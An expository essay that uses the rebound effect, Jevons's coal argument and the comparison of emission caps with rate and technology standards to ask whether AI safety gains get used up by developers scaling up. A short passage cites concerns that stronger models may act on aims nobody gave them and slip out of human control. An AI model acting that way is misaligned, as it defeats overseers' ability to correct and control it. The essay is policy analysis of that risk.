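# Emission caps, technology standards and the rebound effect as a model for AI risk

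## Rates, totals and the question about AI

Environmental economists distinguish between reducing the pollution from each unit of an activity and limiting the activity's total pollution. When cars use less fuel per kilometre, driving costs less, so people drive more, and traffic as a whole can pollute as much as before. Economists call the part of the saving lost in this way the rebound effect. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) suspect that when AI becomes safer, the companies that build it may similarly use up the gain by making more powerful systems, making them faster or releasing them more widely.

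### Rate and scale

The total harm from an activity is the harm per unit of activity, the rate, multiplied by the number of units, the scale:

total harm = rate × scale

A driver who covers 12,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 0.06 litres of petrol per kilometre uses 720 litres. If she switches to a car that burns 0.05 litres per kilometre and drives as before, she uses 600 litres and saves 120. But each kilometre now costs her a sixth less in fuel, so she may drive more, perhaps by taking a job further out of town or giving up the train. If she drives 13,200 kilometres, she uses 660 litres and loses half of the expected saving, which is a rebound of 50 per cent. At 14,400 kilometres she is back to 720 litres. Beyond that, she uses more petrol than she did in the old car, which economists call backfire.

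If the rate falls by a fraction *x*, the scale has to grow by *x*/(1 − *x*) to cancel the gain. Growth of a fifth cancels a cut of one sixth, but it takes a tenfold expansion to cancel a cut of nine tenths, so a large enough cut is hard to undo.

Governments estimate pollution with the same multiplication. NAEI's *Emission factors*, a page of the United Kingdom's official emissions inventory, has it as "Emission = Factor x Activity", with the factors for road transport in grammes per kilometre. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, adds a term for control equipment:

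E = A × EF × (1 − ER/100)

Here A is the activity, EF the emission factor and ER the percentage of emissions that the equipment removes. The formula treats A as independent of ER. This causes no problem in an inventory, where officials enter the activity that took place, but it misleads anyone who predicts next year's pollution from last year's activity and a better filter.

### Three kinds of rule

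A technology standard requires particular equipment or methods. A government might order every coal-fired power station to install a scrubber, a device that washes sulphur dioxide out of the smoke. The scrubber lowers the emission rate as far as it can, but the station may still run for as many hours as its owner likes.

A rate standard, which economists also call an intensity standard, sets an emission rate and lets the owner decide how to meet it. It, too, places no limit on total output. In June 2014 the EPA proposed a rate standard for American power plants. According to the Congressional Research Service, each state would have had to reach a goal by 2030, measured in pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity.

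A cap limits total emissions. The same 2014 proposal allowed states to convert their rate goals into targets in metric tons. Suppose a state's plants emit half a ton per megawatt-hour and generate 10 million megawatt-hours a year, for a total of 5 million tons. If demand grows by a tenth, a rate standard of half a ton lets the plants emit 5.5 million tons, while a cap of 5 million tons requires them to cut their rate to about 0.45 tons or sell less electricity. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, used this reasoning to urge the EPA to make states limit tons. It cited the US acid rain programme, which had already moved to limits in tons of sulphur dioxide per year.

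A cap has this effect only when it binds, that is, when people would otherwise exceed it. If the limit in the example had been 7 million tons, it would not have constrained the plants, and cleaner equipment could have led to more generation, just as it would with no cap. When the cap binds, a cleaner plant may still generate more, as long as total emissions stay within the cap.

Regulators sometimes cap an input instead of the harm it causes. A litre of petrol releases a nearly fixed weight of carbon dioxide, so a limit on litres sold would work almost as well as a limit on emissions, and fuel is much easier to measure at the pump than exhaust is on the road. Capping the input works as long as the harm rises and falls with it.

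### Jevons and coal

The idea that a lower rate can itself increase the scale of an activity is older than environmental economics. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons rejected the common belief that better engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal last longer, calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas". He began from the same identity: the coal an industry uses is the number of works multiplied by the average number of tons each consumes. If a blast furnace needs less coal to make the same iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and the additional furnaces burn more coal than the greater efficiency saves. In Scotland, the coal needed per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount while total consumption had risen tenfold, which implies that output grew more than thirtyfold.

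These figures do not prove that greater efficiency caused the growth. A country building railways would have bought much more iron anyway, and Jevons could not observe what would have happened in Scotland without the better furnaces. He also did not think that increased use cancels every saving. He excluded household coal, about a third of the total, from his argument and expected most savings there to last.

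In the second edition, Jevons estimated that steam engines had become at least ten times as efficient in less than a century. Thomas Savery's early engine had wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to use. Its rate of coal consumption was so high that its total consumption was zero.

### The same sum for AI

General-purpose AI means systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, because the boundary moves as the technology improves.

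Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes chips, data centres and electricity in the term and distinguishes three uses: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them less likely to do harm. Because some compute goes into lowering the rate, it is not a pure measure of scale the way kilometres are.

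The harm here is a catastrophe, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. It could result from misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. A catastrophe could also happen without a malicious person. According to Gan, as models become stronger, the chance grows that they will act on aims nobody meant to give them, and people will find it harder to keep them under control.

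For AI, the rate in the identity is the chance of catastrophe per unit of capability or use. Developers lower it through safety work, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, testing them before release and guarding them against theft. Gan treats the results of safety research as a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger at every later level of capability. Developers also choose the scale, which is how capable the systems are, how quickly new ones are released and how many people and machines use them.

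Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of scale carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and that a company goes to two units. The total risk is about 2 per cent. Safety researchers then halve the rate to 0.5 per cent per unit. If the company stays at two units, the total risk falls to about 1 per cent, but if it moves to four, the risk returns to about 2 per cent. Multiplying the rate by the scale is an approximation, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Ten independent risks of 1 per cent, for example, combine to 9.6 per cent rather than 10. The difference hardly matters for small risks. A more serious difficulty is that nobody has an agreed unit for capability or a way to measure the chance of catastrophe.

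An AI system that its developer considers too dangerous to release is like Savery's engine. It causes no harm through release, however high its rate of harm would be. If safety work makes the developer willing to release it, its use outside the developer grows from zero, so total risk can rise. The world may still be better off for having the system, as Britain was for having the steam engine.

Do AI developers respond to gains in safety by scaling up, and if so, how much of each gain does the increase in scale offset? Would a ceiling on total risk prevent this?

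The second question matters because a rule about AI can resemble a technology standard. A safeguard requirement makes a developer adopt a specific protection, such as an outside audit, a misuse filter or a security measure. Like the order to install scrubbers, it does not limit scale. An absolute risk ceiling would instead limit the estimated probability of a catastrophe, whatever safeguards the developer used to stay below it. If developers use little of their safety gains to scale up, safeguard requirements achieve most of the expected reduction in risk, and a ceiling has to be justified on other grounds. If developers use most of those gains to scale up, even many safeguards could leave total risk about where it started.

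### Who has drawn the comparison

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, Joel Christoph proposes a cap on the compute available for high-stakes training runs. Permits would be tradable, and safer developers would need fewer of them. His model is the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005 with a limit on total emissions and permits that companies could trade. He argues that compute suits a cap because cloud companies already meter and bill it. He also recalls that European regulators at first handed out too many permits, so the cap did not bind and the price crashed, and that they later tightened it. He concedes the main weakness of the parallel, which is that "compute is not harm". His case rests on incentives and measurement and does not involve the rebound effect.

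In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell approaches the subject through risk compensation, in which people behave more dangerously because they or their equipment have become safer. The arithmetic is the same as for the rebound effect, with danger in place of fuel. The standard example is a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that drivers had largely offset the safety improvements in their cars by driving more dangerously. Trammell notes that many later studies of other cases found little or no compensation.

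Trammell compares safety work to better technology for growing carrots. If a government pays for that technology, carrots become cheaper and people eat more of them. Safety work similarly reduces the risk that each further step in capability adds, so a developer that weighs capability against risk may well take more steps. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes models more reliable, but it may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Trammell does not know how large the effect is for AI, and he offers his argument as a way of thinking about the question. He mentions a cap on capability as an alternative where safety work seems likely to lead developers to increase capability a lot.

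Rivalry between companies could strengthen that response. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an online tool for exploring the trade-off between safety and performance, treats competition as the key difference between AI and everyday cases such as seatbelts, because a company may accept more risk to get ahead of its rivals.

### Energy is a separate question

Jevons's name already appears often in discussions of AI, usually in connection with electricity. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that efficiency alone cannot guarantee a smaller environmental footprint for AI. They note that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although the hardware kept getting more efficient. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review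 of AI's environmental risks, describes a similar case at Meta, whose engineers found that the company's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses.

Luccioni and colleagues also cite Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who point out that forecasts of soaring energy use during the dot-com boom of the early 2000s did not come true, partly because forecasters had missed how much more efficient data centres would become. Rising chip shipments do not prove a rebound effect either, since demand for AI would have grown in those years even if chips had not improved.

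Whoever is right, the dispute is about total electricity use, which utilities measure every day, rather than the risk of catastrophe. That total is the electricity used per calculation (the rate) multiplied by the number of calculations (the scale). A chip that does the same work on half the electricity lowers the rate, but it does not make a calculation less likely to contribute to a catastrophe. It also makes compute cheaper, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a more capable model. Progress on the energy rate can therefore increase the scale on which the risk of catastrophe depends.

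## How the rebound effect works and how large it is

People use petrol and electricity to get to work, heat a room or light a street, which economists call energy services. With petrol at 1.50 euros a litre, the driver in the earlier example paid 9 cents a kilometre for fuel in her old car and pays 7.5 cents in the new one. If a weekend trip is worth 8 cents a kilometre to her, she would not have made it in the old car but will in the new one.

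Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines the rebound as

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The expected saving is what an engineer would calculate assuming that nobody changes their behaviour. A rebound above 100 per cent is called backfire, and the rebound is negative when people save more than expected.

### From a cheaper kilometre to the rebound

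How much more people drive depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Economists usually write it with a minus sign because use and price move in opposite directions, but the figures here omit the sign.

Suppose the elasticity is the same at every price. Let *f* be the fuel a car burns per kilometre, *p* the price of fuel and η the elasticity. The distance people drive is then

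K = A × (p × f)^(−η)

where A stands for everything else that affects driving, such as income and the distance to work. Fuel use is the distance multiplied by the fuel per kilometre:

F = f × K = A × p^(−η) × f^(1 − η)

If *f* falls by 1 per cent, fuel use falls by about (1 − η) per cent, compared with the 1 per cent the engineer expected. For small improvements, the rebound is therefore 1 − (1 − η) = η, the price elasticity of demand for the service.

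When the efficiency improvement is large, the rebound differs from the elasticity. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 0.08 litres per kilometre, using 800 litres, and then buys a car that burns half as much. The expected saving is 400 litres. With an elasticity of 0.3, halving the fuel cost per kilometre raises the distance by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23 per cent, to about 12,300 kilometres. She uses 492 litres and saves 308, so she loses 92 of the expected 400, a rebound of 23 per cent. The rebound equals the percentage rise in driving only because fuel per kilometre exactly halved. With an elasticity of 1.2, she drives about 23,000 kilometres and burns 919 litres, 15 per cent more than in the old car. The rebound is then 130 per cent. A rebound above 100 per cent is called backfire, and it occurs when the elasticity is greater than 1. At an elasticity of exactly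 1, people spend the same amount on fuel however efficient the car is.

Because of this link, economists can estimate the rebound without observing efficient cars. They measure how much less people drive when petrol becomes more expensive and assume that people respond to a more efficient engine in the same way. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, warn that this may not be true. Drivers see the price of petrol every time they fill up but may hardly notice their car's fuel consumption, in which case the method overestimates the rebound. Of the studies they cite that compare the two responses, one found a weaker response to efficiency than to price, another found no difference and a third found a stronger response to efficiency.

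### Where the rest of the saving goes

The extra driving is the direct rebound. The indirect rebound comes from how the driver spends the money she has left. She may spend it on a flight, which burns a lot of fuel, or on books, which take little energy to make. Its size depends on how much energy each euro buys in its new use compared with the old one. Petrol contains a lot of energy per euro, and producing it takes additional energy, so moving money from petrol to almost anything else can reduce energy use further. The economist Karen Turner has argued that the indirect rebound may be negative for this reason.

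The size of the rebound also depends on whether one counts energy or carbon emissions. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of Scandinavian households in which better efficiency cut energy use, with a rebound of about 40 per cent, but raised carbon emissions. The households saved electricity that already came from clean sources and spent the money on things that caused more emissions.

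The economy-wide rebound adds the effects that reach people who never bought the efficient car. When millions of drivers need less petrol, its price falls and others buy more of it. For small changes, the share of the saving lost in this way is

d ÷ (d + s)

where *d* is the elasticity of demand for the fuel and *s* is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent. If *d* is 0.4 and *s* is 1, other buyers take back 29 per cent. If producers hardly respond to price, so that *s* is 0.2, and *d* is 0.6, they take back 75 per cent. The fraction stays below one as long as producers respond at all, so a falling fuel price cannot cause backfire by itself. For oil, Gillingham and colleagues expect this effect to be 20 to 30 per cent, because they think that oil companies adjust their output a great deal in the long run.

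Many arguments for economy-wide backfire rely on growth instead. Cheaper energy makes industries more productive, and those that use a lot of energy can cut their prices and expand, as Jevons's ironworks did. An invention can also spread to other industries, for example when work on lighter aircraft leads to lighter cars. In 1992 the economist Harry Saunders put this argument into a standard growth model and named it the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate, after Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes, who had revived Jevons's idea around 1980. The postulate is that, at a given energy price, efficiency improvements that pay for themselves raise an economy's energy use above what it would have been without them.

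In Saunders's model, firms produce a single good from capital, labour and energy, and an efficiency gain lets each unit of energy do more work. Stern gives the short-run result as

rebound = σ ÷ (1 − S)

Here *S* is energy's share of costs, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily firms replace workers and machines with energy when energy becomes relatively cheaper. If energy is a tenth of costs and σ is 0.7, the rebound is 78 per cent in the short run and about 83 per cent once firms have had time to invest. At that cost share, backfire occurs in the short run if σ is above 0.9. If firms cannot replace other inputs with energy, σ and the rebound are both zero.

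The outcome therefore depends on σ, and some research puts it anywhere between 0.6 and 1, a range consistent with both large savings and backfire. Gillingham and colleagues also object that a model with only one good assumes its conclusion, because its consumers treat energy-hungry products as perfect substitutes for all others. They expect the growth effect to be small because real firms and households are likely to use energy alongside other things much more than in place of them. Their objection weakens the postulate as a general law, but it does not rule out backfire in a particular industry.

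### Evidence from drivers and households

Gillingham and colleagues collected studies that covered rich countries and used methods that could separate the effect of price from other differences between people. The table lists some of these studies, with each elasticity converted into the direct rebound it implies.

| Place and period | What people used | Implied direct rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2003–2004 | Household electricity | 10% |
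| California, 1999–2007 | Household electricity | 9% |
| Connecticut, 2011 | Household electricity | 12% |
| Canada, 1990–2004 | Driving | 8% |
| California, 2001–2009 | Driving in new cars | 23% |
| Germany, 1997–2009 | Driving | 46% |
| United States, 1975–1980 | Petrol | 21–34% |
| United States, 2001–2006 | Petrol | 3–8% |

Most of the estimates in their review fall between 5 and 25 per cent. Estimates for Germany are higher, perhaps because German drivers have better public transport to switch to and from. Most of these studies cover short periods, and people can change more over longer ones, for instance by moving further from work. *The rebound effect in road transport*, a meta-analysis of 1,120 estimates from 74 studies, reports averages of 10 to 12 per cent in the short run and 26 to 29 per cent in the long run.

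Efficient products usually differ from the old ones in other ways too, which complicates studies of how people use them. In an American field experiment, households received efficient washing machines that were also larger and gentler on clothes. They washed only slightly more, with an elasticity of 0.06. In Mexico, the government subsidised new refrigerators and air conditioners for people who handed in old ones. Electricity use fell by only 7 per cent after a household replaced its refrigerator and rose after it replaced its air conditioner. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the new refrigerators may have been bigger and the air conditioners quieter, and the subsidy left people with more money. The Mexican result is a good measure of what the programme achieved, but it does not isolate the effect of efficiency.

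More efficient cars can also be less appealing in other ways. In *Vehicle miles (not) traveled*, West, Hoekstra and colleagues (2017) studied Cash for Clunkers, an American scheme that paid people to trade in old cars that used a lot of fuel. Only old cars below a fuel-economy threshold qualified, so households just either side of it were similar except in whether they could get the money. The scheme's fuel-economy rules led buyers to choose cars that were cheaper to run but smaller and less powerful, and these households did not drive more. The cars' smaller size and lower power seem to have offset the effect of lower running costs. Linn, in *The Rebound Effect for Passenger Vehicles*, had already criticised earlier estimates for assuming, among other things, that a car's fuel economy is unrelated to its other features.

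Rebound estimates are higher when researchers include the savings that households spend elsewhere. Stern reports a British study that combined direct and indirect effects and estimated rebounds of 41 per cent for gas, 48 per cent for electricity and 78 per cent for vehicle fuel. The study followed spending through the supply chains of other goods but left out economy-wide price changes.

### Evidence from whole economies

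To include those changes, most researchers simulate an economy. A computable general equilibrium model is a large set of equations for how firms, households and markets respond to each other's prices. Researchers run it with and without an improvement in energy efficiency and compare the results. Brockway and colleagues reviewed 21 such studies and found an average rebound of 58 per cent and a median of 55. Thirteen of the 21 had central estimates of about 50 per cent or more. When the researchers varied their assumptions, the estimates ranged from about 12 per cent to over 200.

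Some of that spread reflects real differences between economies. In similar models, better efficiency in industry led to a rebound of about 30 per cent for the United Kingdom and over 100 per cent for Scotland. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so its producers can find plenty of customers for extra output when their costs fall, whereas the United Kingdom as a whole exports little electricity. Much of the spread, however, comes from the values modellers choose for the ease of substitution, which are only loosely based on measurements.

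Brockway and colleagues also reviewed 12 studies that used other methods and found an average rebound of 71 per cent. That average deserves little weight, since one study reported national rebounds from −2,716 per cent in Brazil to 636 per cent in Indonesia. Brockway and colleagues conclude that economy-wide rebounds may erode more than half of the expected savings.

Some researchers have more recently tried to estimate the rebound directly from national statistics. Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019), in *Macroeconomic Time-Series Evidence That Energy Efficiency Improvements Do Not Save Energy*, estimated a rebound of around 100 per cent for the United States. Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, extended the method to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. They used monthly figures for energy use, energy prices and national income,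 mostly from 2008 to 2019, and predicted each from recent values of all three. To allow for other influences, they condensed between 41 and 56 further economic series into two summary measures and included these in the prediction.

Actual energy use differs from the prediction every month. Berner and colleagues used a statistical technique to split these differences into independent causes, and they labelled the cause with the largest immediate effect on energy use as a change in energy efficiency. They found that energy use dropped at once after such a change and then climbed back. After two years, the five countries had lost 78 to 101 per cent of the initial saving, and the margins of error all included 100 per cent.

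The studies' weak point is how they identify efficiency improvements, since anything that lowers energy use without first changing income or prices could be counted as one. An unusually mild winter month that the seasonal adjustment did not remove would cut energy use, and the return to normal weather would then look like a complete rebound. Stern, who worked on both studies, conceded in 2020 that it was easy to question whether the first, American one had really identified an improvement in efficiency. The speed of the estimated rebound is also surprising. If extra driving and heating take back about a quarter of the savings, prices and growth would have to take back the rest within two years, although growth works partly through slow investment.

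Longer histories also point to large rebounds. Over three centuries, people spent a roughly constant share of national income on lighting while lamps became vastly more efficient. This implies a direct rebound of 100 per cent for lighting, assuming that demand for light grows in proportion to income and that efficiency alone explains its falling price. Poor countries today use about as much energy per unit of income as rich countries did at the same income, although they can buy much more efficient products. People there may have shifted towards goods that need more energy because efficiency made those goods cheaper, or because people buy more of them as they become richer. In a model by the economist Rob Hart that allows for both explanations, rebound cancels only about half of the expected saving.

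The newest studies have not narrowed the range. In *Worldwide Rebound Effects*, Bordón-Lesme, Chen and Freire González (2025) used a single method to estimate direct and indirect rebounds for 43 countries and five groups of remaining countries, and found backfire for energy as a whole in 27 of the 48. Their method tracks the energy that goes into each product and holds prices fixed, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about where households spend the money they save. In *On decomposing the energy rebound effect*, Tan and Walheer (2025) put the average rebound in China's logistics industry at 76 per cent, with large differences between provinces. In *Energy efficiency and energy rebound across heterogeneous technologies*, Edziah, Kazukauskas and Adom (2026) criticise earlier comparisons of countries for assuming that all countries have access to the same technology.

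### Why the estimates disagree

Household studies and economy-wide studies mostly measure different things. Families on either side of the Cash for Clunkers threshold face the same petrol prices and economic conditions. If efficient cars make petrol cheaper, both groups drive more, so comparing them doesn't show that effect. This design is good at finding the direct rebound because it removes other influences, including the other rebound channels.

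A study of a whole economy can in principle include every channel of the rebound effect, but researchers can't observe the same economy without the efficiency improvements. Modellers therefore rely on assumptions about substitution, and time-series researchers rely on assumptions about which unexpected changes count as efficiency improvements.

In an experiment in Rwanda, the government subsidised efficient cookstoves in randomly chosen villages. Because people buy cooking fuel on local markets, the fuel price can fall in one village without falling in the next. Munyehirwe, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Efficiency and Local Macro Rebound Effects*, used this to look for changes among villagers who had not adopted the stoves. They found that the response through prices takes different forms depending on local conditions. This method can detect rebound through local prices,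 but not through the growth of a national economy.

Studies also differ in whether they count the cost of the improvement. Most economy-wide models assume that better technology is free. If people have to pay more for an efficient product, they have less to spend on other things, and the rebound shrinks. Stern cites a theoretical analysis by Don Fullerton and Chi Ta in which tightening a costly efficiency rule saves more energy than the rule requires.

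Without these differences, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Gillingham and colleagues, who think the rebound has received too much attention, still allow for a total of up to 60 per cent in most cases: 30 from households, 25 from fuel prices and 5 from growth. That is close to the average in the models Brockway and colleagues reviewed. The evidence for a direct rebound of 10 to 30 per cent in rich countries is strong, and a total of around 50 per cent is plausible. Estimates of 100 per cent come from methods that may be measuring something other than the rebound.

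### When the rebound is large

Averages hide big differences between uses of energy. The rebound is large where the cost of energy limits use. In *Jevons' Paradox*, the blogger Andy Masley imagines cars that travel one mile on a gallon of petrol, so that only a few rich people can afford to drive them. If cars travelled 30 miles on a gallon instead, almost everyone would buy one and total fuel use would soar. But if fuel makes up a tenth of a service's cost, halving fuel use lowers that cost by only a twentieth, so few people will notice and the rebound will be small. A Norwegian model reviewed by Brockway and colleagues gives a modest rebound in fishing and road transport and one above 100 per cent in metals, an industry with large energy bills.

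The rebound effect is also large where people have much less of something than they want. Light was so expensive for most of history that people used little of it, and they could use many times more when it became cheaper. A household with a cheaper washing machine, by contrast, has no more dirty clothes to wash than before. The fall in the American petrol figures between the late 1970s and the early 2000s fits this pattern, since richer drivers may already have been making most of the trips they wanted, but the studies behind those figures do not prove this.

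Demand can grow further when a technology gains new uses. A better refrigerator still only keeps food cold, but the improved steam engine went from pumping out mines to driving factories, ships and trains. Economists who estimate elasticity from existing users' responses to small price changes will miss this kind of growth, because the future users are not yet in the data.

A large rebound is not in itself a loss, because the extra trips are worth something to the people who make them. Gillingham and colleagues count the rebound as a benefit unless it severely harms others. Masley gives the example of solar panels. As they became cheaper, factories made far more of them and used more energy doing so, but the panels prevent more emissions than making them causes.

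In the analogy to AI, danger corresponds to the cost of fuel. Safety work may cause a large rebound if fear of a catastrophe is holding a developer back, and a much smaller one if the developer is short of chips, money or customers.

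## Technology standards, rate limits and emission caps compared

Suppose a country's drivers burn 100 units of fuel a year, and carmakers develop an engine that uses half as much fuel per kilometre. If the price elasticity of driving is 0.3, people with the new engine drive 23 per cent further, as in the earlier example. The country's fuel savings depend on the rule its government adopts.

### The same cars under three rules

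Under a technology standard, the government requires every car to have the new engine. Driving rises from 100 to 123, so fuel use falls to half of 123, about 62 units, rather than the 50 an engineer would have expected.

Under a rate standard, the government limits the fuel a car may burn per kilometre to half the old figure and lets carmakers choose how to meet the limit. If they all fit the new engine, drivers again burn 62 units. If the limit applies to the average car a company sells, the company can also comply by selling more small cars, perhaps at a lower price, which may put more cars on the road.

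Under a cap, the government issues 50 permits a year, and fuel companies must hand in one for every unit they sell. At the old price of 1.50 euros a litre, drivers with the new engine want 62 units. The companies therefore bid up the price of permits until fuel costs 3 euros a litre, which is enough to discourage the extra driving. Half of that is the cost of the permit. A kilometre now costs what it did in the old car, so people drive as far as they did before.

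| Rule | Driving | Fuel use | Price of a litre | Fuel use if demand for driving grows by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, old engine | 100 | 100 | €1.50 | 125 |
| New engine required | 123 | 62 | €1.50 | 77 |
| Limit per kilometre, met with the new engine | 123 | 62 | €1.50 | 77 |
| Cap of 50, new engine | 100 | 50 | €3.00 | 50, at about €6.30 a litre |
| Cap of 50, old engine | 50 | 50 | about €15 | 50, at about €32 a litre |

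The last row shows why a government that caps emissions still needs better engines. With the old cars, people would have to halve their driving, which at an elasticity of 0.3 takes a tenfold rise in the price of fuel. With better technology, the government can hold total emissions at the cap with a lower fuel price.

Suppose engines then improve further and burn only 40 per cent of the original fuel per kilometre. Fuel use stays at 50, driving rises to 125, and the price of a litre falls to about 1.80 euros. By the formula from the last section, the rebound on this improvement is 100 per cent, because people drive further on the same total instead of saving fuel. Once engines burn less than about 37 per cent of the original, drivers would use fewer than 50 units even if permits were free. The cap then no longer binds, and further improvements lower total fuel use again, though the usual rebound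 offsets part of the saving.

The cap also has drawbacks. It prevents 23 units of driving that people wanted, and the price under it can swing widely. In the table, a quarter more demand doubles the price of a litre. A tax on fuel would fix the price and let the total vary, a trade-off that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974.

### How the wording of a standard changes output

Helfand (1988), in *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control*, compared five forms of pollution rule for a single firm. The firm sells its product at a fixed price and uses two inputs, one that pollutes, such as coal, and one that reduces pollution. Helfand set each rule so that the firm would pollute the same amount, then compared how much it produced.

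The firm's output is highest under a rule requiring a minimum amount of the cleaning input, followed by limits on pollution per unit of output or input (rate limits), a limit on tons of pollution, a limit on the polluting input, and a limit on output. A rate limit leads to more output than a limit on tons because each additional unit of output lets the firm pollute a little more. Profits are highest under the limit on tons because the firm can choose the cheapest way to comply.

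Helfand used this ranking to explain why governments often choose rules that cost firms more. Power stations can cut sulphur dioxide by burning low-sulphur coal, which in the United States comes mostly from the West. Politicians from the East, where coal contains more sulphur, wanted to protect mining jobs, so they backed a requirement to install scrubbers. That requirement removed much of the reason to switch to low-sulphur coal.

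Her equations also show when a technology standard raises pollution. Say each additional unit of the cleaning input removes *c* tons directly. If it also makes coal more productive, the firm burns *h* more units of coal, and each of those releases *a* tons. The share of the saving that the firm loses is

rebound = (a × h) ÷ c

If *c* is 1 ton, *h* is 0.2 units and *a* is 2 tons, the firm loses 40 per cent of the saving. With the same *c* and *a*, pollution rises if *h* is above 0.5. A scrubber doesn't make coal more useful, so its *h* is about zero. An efficient boiler gets more steam from each ton of coal, so its *h* may be large. Among AI safety methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the boiler because it makes models more useful as well as safer. A lock on the room where a company stores its models resembles the scrubber because it makes them safer without making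 them more useful.

Another weakness of rate limits is that a firm can comply by increasing the denominator. Helfand mentions EPA officials who worried about limiting water pollution per unit of water used, because a factory could comply by using more water. A limit on the share of a chatbot's answers that are dangerous would have the same flaw, since more harmless answers would lower the share without preventing any dangerous ones.

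*Standards versus Standards* (Helfand, 1991) found that a limit on pollution per unit of output can lead to "the perverse result that pollution increases". Even a limit on each firm's total emissions does not cap the industry's emissions, because new firms can open with their own allowances.

### How a limit on the rate can raise the total

In January 2007 California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, ordered a low carbon fuel standard, which was to cut the carbon emitted per unit of energy in the state's motor fuels. The proposal aimed for 10 per cent. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) worked out what such a rule does in a market with two fuels, one high in carbon, like petrol, and one lower in carbon, like ethanol made from crops. A company that sells both must keep its average at or below the limit. It then sets its output of each fuel so that

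price = production cost + λ × (β − σ)

Production cost here means the cost of making one more unit. β is the carbon in a unit of that fuel, σ is the limit, and λ is what one more ton of permitted carbon would be worth to the company. For petrol, β is above σ, so the last term is positive and works like a tax. For ethanol, the term is negative and works like a subsidy, because every unit of ethanol lets the company sell more petrol. Ethanol also emits carbon, so an efficient policy would tax both fuels, with the lower tax on ethanol.

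Invented numbers show how total emissions can rise. A unit of petrol emits 10 units of carbon and a unit of ethanol emits 6. Before the rule, drivers buy 90 units of petrol and 10 of ethanol, which emit 960 units of carbon, an average of 9.6. The government limits the average to 9. If λ is 2 cents, the rule taxes petrol at 2 cents a unit and subsidises ethanol at 6 cents.

If companies respond by selling 75 units of petrol and 25 of ethanol, the average is 9 and emissions fall to 900. But if ethanol is easy to expand and drivers are reluctant to give up petrol, companies may sell 84 units of petrol and 28 of ethanol. The average is still 9, but emissions are 1,008, which is 5 per cent more than with no rule. The average has fallen by one sixteenth, so emissions rise whenever total energy sold grows by more than one fifteenth.

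A lax limit is more likely to backfire than a strict one, other things being equal. The subsidy is three times the tax when the limit is 9, close to petrol's 10, but only a third of the tax when the limit is 7. Holland and colleagues also proved that in some markets it is best to have no standard of this kind.

"Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?" suggests that emissions would not rise in practice. It simulated a national standard with a range of plausible values for American supply and demand, and a 10 per cent cut in the permitted carbon per unit of energy lowered emissions, in one case by 45 per cent. In that case people bought about 39 per cent less energy. If ethanol is hard to expand, fuel companies can only bring the average down by selling much less petrol. The standard cost $307 to $2,272 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided, against $60 to $868 for the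 cheapest policy with the same result.

That cheaper policy differs only in dividing today's emissions by the amount of energy sold in some past year, which no company can change. Because the denominator is fixed, the rate standard is a cap on total emissions. In the example, emissions divided by 100 may not exceed 9, so total emissions may not exceed 900.

The increase in Holland and colleagues' model comes from a subsidy created by the rule, so strictly speaking it is not a rebound effect. Drivers do not pay for carbon, so a fuel with less carbon does not by itself make driving cheaper. Holland and colleagues note that their result applies to any policy that regulates a rate when its real target is a total. They give the example of South African schools, where after 1997 the share of pupils who passed the final exam rose while the number who passed fell slightly, partly because some schools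 had responded to pressure to raise their pass rates.

### American fuel and sulphur

In 1975 the US Congress required carmakers to raise the average fuel economy of their new cars to 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985. This was about double the average for new cars in the early 1970s, so the rule resembles the worked example. It gave companies a reason to improve engines but drivers no reason to drive less. Holland and colleagues cite a 1983 analysis by John Kwoka, who showed that a carmaker with market power may sell more cars in total under such a rule, which can offset some or all of the fuel savings.

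The distance Americans drove more than doubled between 1975 and 2005. Lower fuel costs per kilometre explain only a small part of this growth, and the rest came from a larger and richer population. With a rebound of 10 to 30 per cent, the fuel-economy rule still saved most of the fuel it was meant to save. A rate standard does not limit growth from population and income, which in this case mattered more than the rebound.

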